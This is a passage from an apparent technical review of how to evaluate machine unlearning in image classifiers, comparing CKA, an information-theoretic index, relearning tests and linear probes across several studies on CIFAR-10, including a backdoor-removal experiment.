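To see whether these differences exceed ordinary variation, they repeatedly resampled the ten retrained models and found that CKA between pairs ranged from 0.777 to 0.836. The control fell within this range, but every unlearning method fell outside it.

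SCRUB passes the probe test almost perfectly but fails on CKA, scoring even lower than the original model, which had forgotten nothing. A low CKA therefore means that the network arranges airplanes differently from a retrained one, not that more of the class remains. CKA measured on the forget set alone compares airplanes only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the network can tell airplanes from trucks. Of the unlearning methods in the table, POUR-P is the closest to retraining on CKA but the furthest from it on probe accuracy. Evaluators should use the probe to check whether a class is still recognisable, and CKA to check whether the network as a whole looks retrained.

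Yong and colleagues also compared each set's average representation before and after unlearning. On the retained images, where few people would look for changes, SCRUB moved the average 4.6 times as far as retraining did, and partly in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on those images was 99.0%, so the shift was not visible in the outputs.

The choice of layer matters for CKA too. At the first three of the four layers examined, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which a network would learn from any photographs, so a high score there is almost no evidence of forgetting.

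### Mutual information, layer by layer

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, propose a single score that covers several layers, the information difference index or IDI. It uses the mutual information between a layer's representation Z and a label Y that records whether an image belongs to the forgotten data,

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

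This is how much seeing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who makes the best possible use of the hidden layer, while output entropy measures only the uncertainty in the network's own prediction.

For the unlearned, retrained and original models u, r and o,

IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^u; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)] / Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^o; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)].

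The score is 0 for a model that matches the retrained model, 1 for the original model, and negative if unlearning has removed more information than retraining would. For example, if the information adds up to 1.5 nats over the layers of the original model, 1.0 for the retrained model and 1.4 for the unlearned one, the IDI is 0.8.

The evaluator needs the original model, a retrained model and a way to estimate mutual information, which usually means training another network at each layer. If that network is too weak to find the information, the estimate will be too low. Errors can also cancel in the sum, such as when one layer has 0.2 nats too much and another has 0.2 nats too little, so each layer's value is worth reporting beside the total.

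### Relearning and its controls

Relearning tests measure what someone could do with the remaining information. As with Golatkar and colleagues' relearning times, the result means little without a retrained model as a control. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on five airplane images and counted the epochs until accuracy on test images of airplanes reached 90%. POUR-D, a relative of POUR-P, trains the network instead of only projecting its last hidden layer.

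| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than any retrained network and kept far more of their accuracy on the other classes. Their speeds are uncertain because each method had only three runs, but their ranges don't overlap with those of the retrained networks. SCRUB had the shortest measured relearning time, but by the time it relearned the class, it got every retained image wrong. The simplest explanation is that it had started to label every image an airplane, which requires no knowledge of airplanes.

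Amnesiac never reached 90% in the relearning test, although a probe of its network recognised 74.7% of airplanes. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled airplanes, while the relearning test used five, so the failure to relearn may only show that five images were too few. The source-free relearning study found a similar sensitivity to the choice of training vectors.

Relearning is more convincing when a network that never saw the data performs badly. *Forgetting by Rewriting* tests such a case with a backdoor. The researchers added a small white patch to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same false label. The trained network gave that label to 94.6% of test images with the patch. The simplified SalUn, which had access to only a tenth of the altered images, reduced that rate to 0.1%.

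They then fitted a new last layer on the unlearned network's representations of all the training images, including the altered ones, and the patch worked again on 95.0% of images. The same procedure with a network trained without any altered images gave 1.5%, so nearly all of the recovered effect came from the earlier training. The contrast is weaker for a backdoor that blends faint noise into the whole image. With a new last layer, that attack worked on 99.9% of images in the unlearned network, but also on 57.5% in the clean network.

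After an edit of the last hidden layer, the patch still worked on about 40% of images. One training step on 120 normal and eight altered images raised this to 97%. The clean network stayed at 1% after the same step, and a new kind of patch reached only 2% on the edited network. The edited network had therefore kept something specific to the original patch, and wasn't simply quick to learn any patch.

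### Individual images are harder to find inside the network

All these results concern whole classes or backdoors. A class probe is of little use for testing random-sample forgetting, because the network should still recognise cats after forgetting some photographs of them.

Individual photographs may also leave no trace inside the network that a simple probe could find. *Forgetting by Rewriting* compared the average last-layer representation of 1,000 random training images with that of the rest of the training data, before any unlearning. The squared distance was 1.08 times what chance alone would produce, compared with 1.04 times for images the network had never seen. Yet the same network's outputs did contain traces. Comparing its score for each of the 1,000 images with the scores from retrained networks distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing.

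Tests that look inside the network are therefore not always more sensitive than tests of its outputs. If someone wants a few photographs deleted, a per-image membership test is likely to find more traces of them than a class probe or a comparison of averages, though passing it can't prove the photographs were removed.

### Why probe results disagree

*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) reports a linear-probe accuracy of 16% for SalUn on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues found 92.6%, and *Forgetting by Rewriting* found 87.6% with a simplified version of SalUn. Taken at face value, 16% would mean that SalUn removes far more than retraining does, while the other two results mean that it removes almost nothing.

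Such differences are less surprising given how much probe results vary between models that should be nearly the same. The three studies below all used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed one class and probed the last hidden layer.

| | Yong and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | *Forgetting by Rewriting* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten class | Airplane | One class, averaged results | Cat |
| How the probe trained | Gradient descent, 10 epochs | New linear layer on all classes | Ridge regression, solved exactly |
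| Images used for the score | The forget set | Test images | Validation images |
| Original model | 98.2% | 94.0% | 85.1% |
| Retrained model | 45.1% | 77.4% | 65.8% |

The retrained models differ by 32 points, although none of them had trained on the forgotten class. Cats are harder to recognise than airplanes, which probably explains the low figure for the original model in the last column. The difference in difficulty can't explain why Yong and colleagues have the highest result for the original model and the lowest for the retrained one. Their probe trained for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, which is enough when a class already forms a tight cluster but may be too short when it overlaps with others. Ridge regression has no stopping point, so it avoids this problem. Yong and colleagues' networks also started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which could have changed the features.

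The choice of layer can matter just as much. In the backdoor experiment, a new linear layer on the original network recovered the patch's effect on 60% of images when it used the second of the network's four stages, 81% when it used the third, and 94% when it used the last hidden layer.

The probe's result depends heavily on its training data. A probe trained only on retained images has no examples of the forgotten class and will almost never predict it. One trained on a handful of forgotten images among 45,000 retained ones may do little better. The result also depends on the unlearning settings. A higher learning rate or a longer run of SalUn could damage the features, which would usually lower probe accuracy on the retained classes too.

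The 16% is therefore hard to interpret without the same probe's results on the original model and a retrained one. If the probe scores 90% on the original and 60% on the retrained model, that version of SalUn removed more than retraining did. If it scores 20% on the retrained model, the probe is just weaker than the others. For now, the evidence that SalUn leaves a CIFAR-10 class easy to recover is stronger. Two studies with retrained controls found this using different kinds of probe, and the source-free relearning study found it without a probe.

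Results from different studies agree much better when they are expressed as differences from a retrained model. For SCRUB, Yong and colleagues report a probe accuracy of 46.0% and Gao and colleagues report 74.8%. The first is 0.9 points above that study's retrained model and the second is 2.6 points below, so both studies found SCRUB close to retraining on this test.
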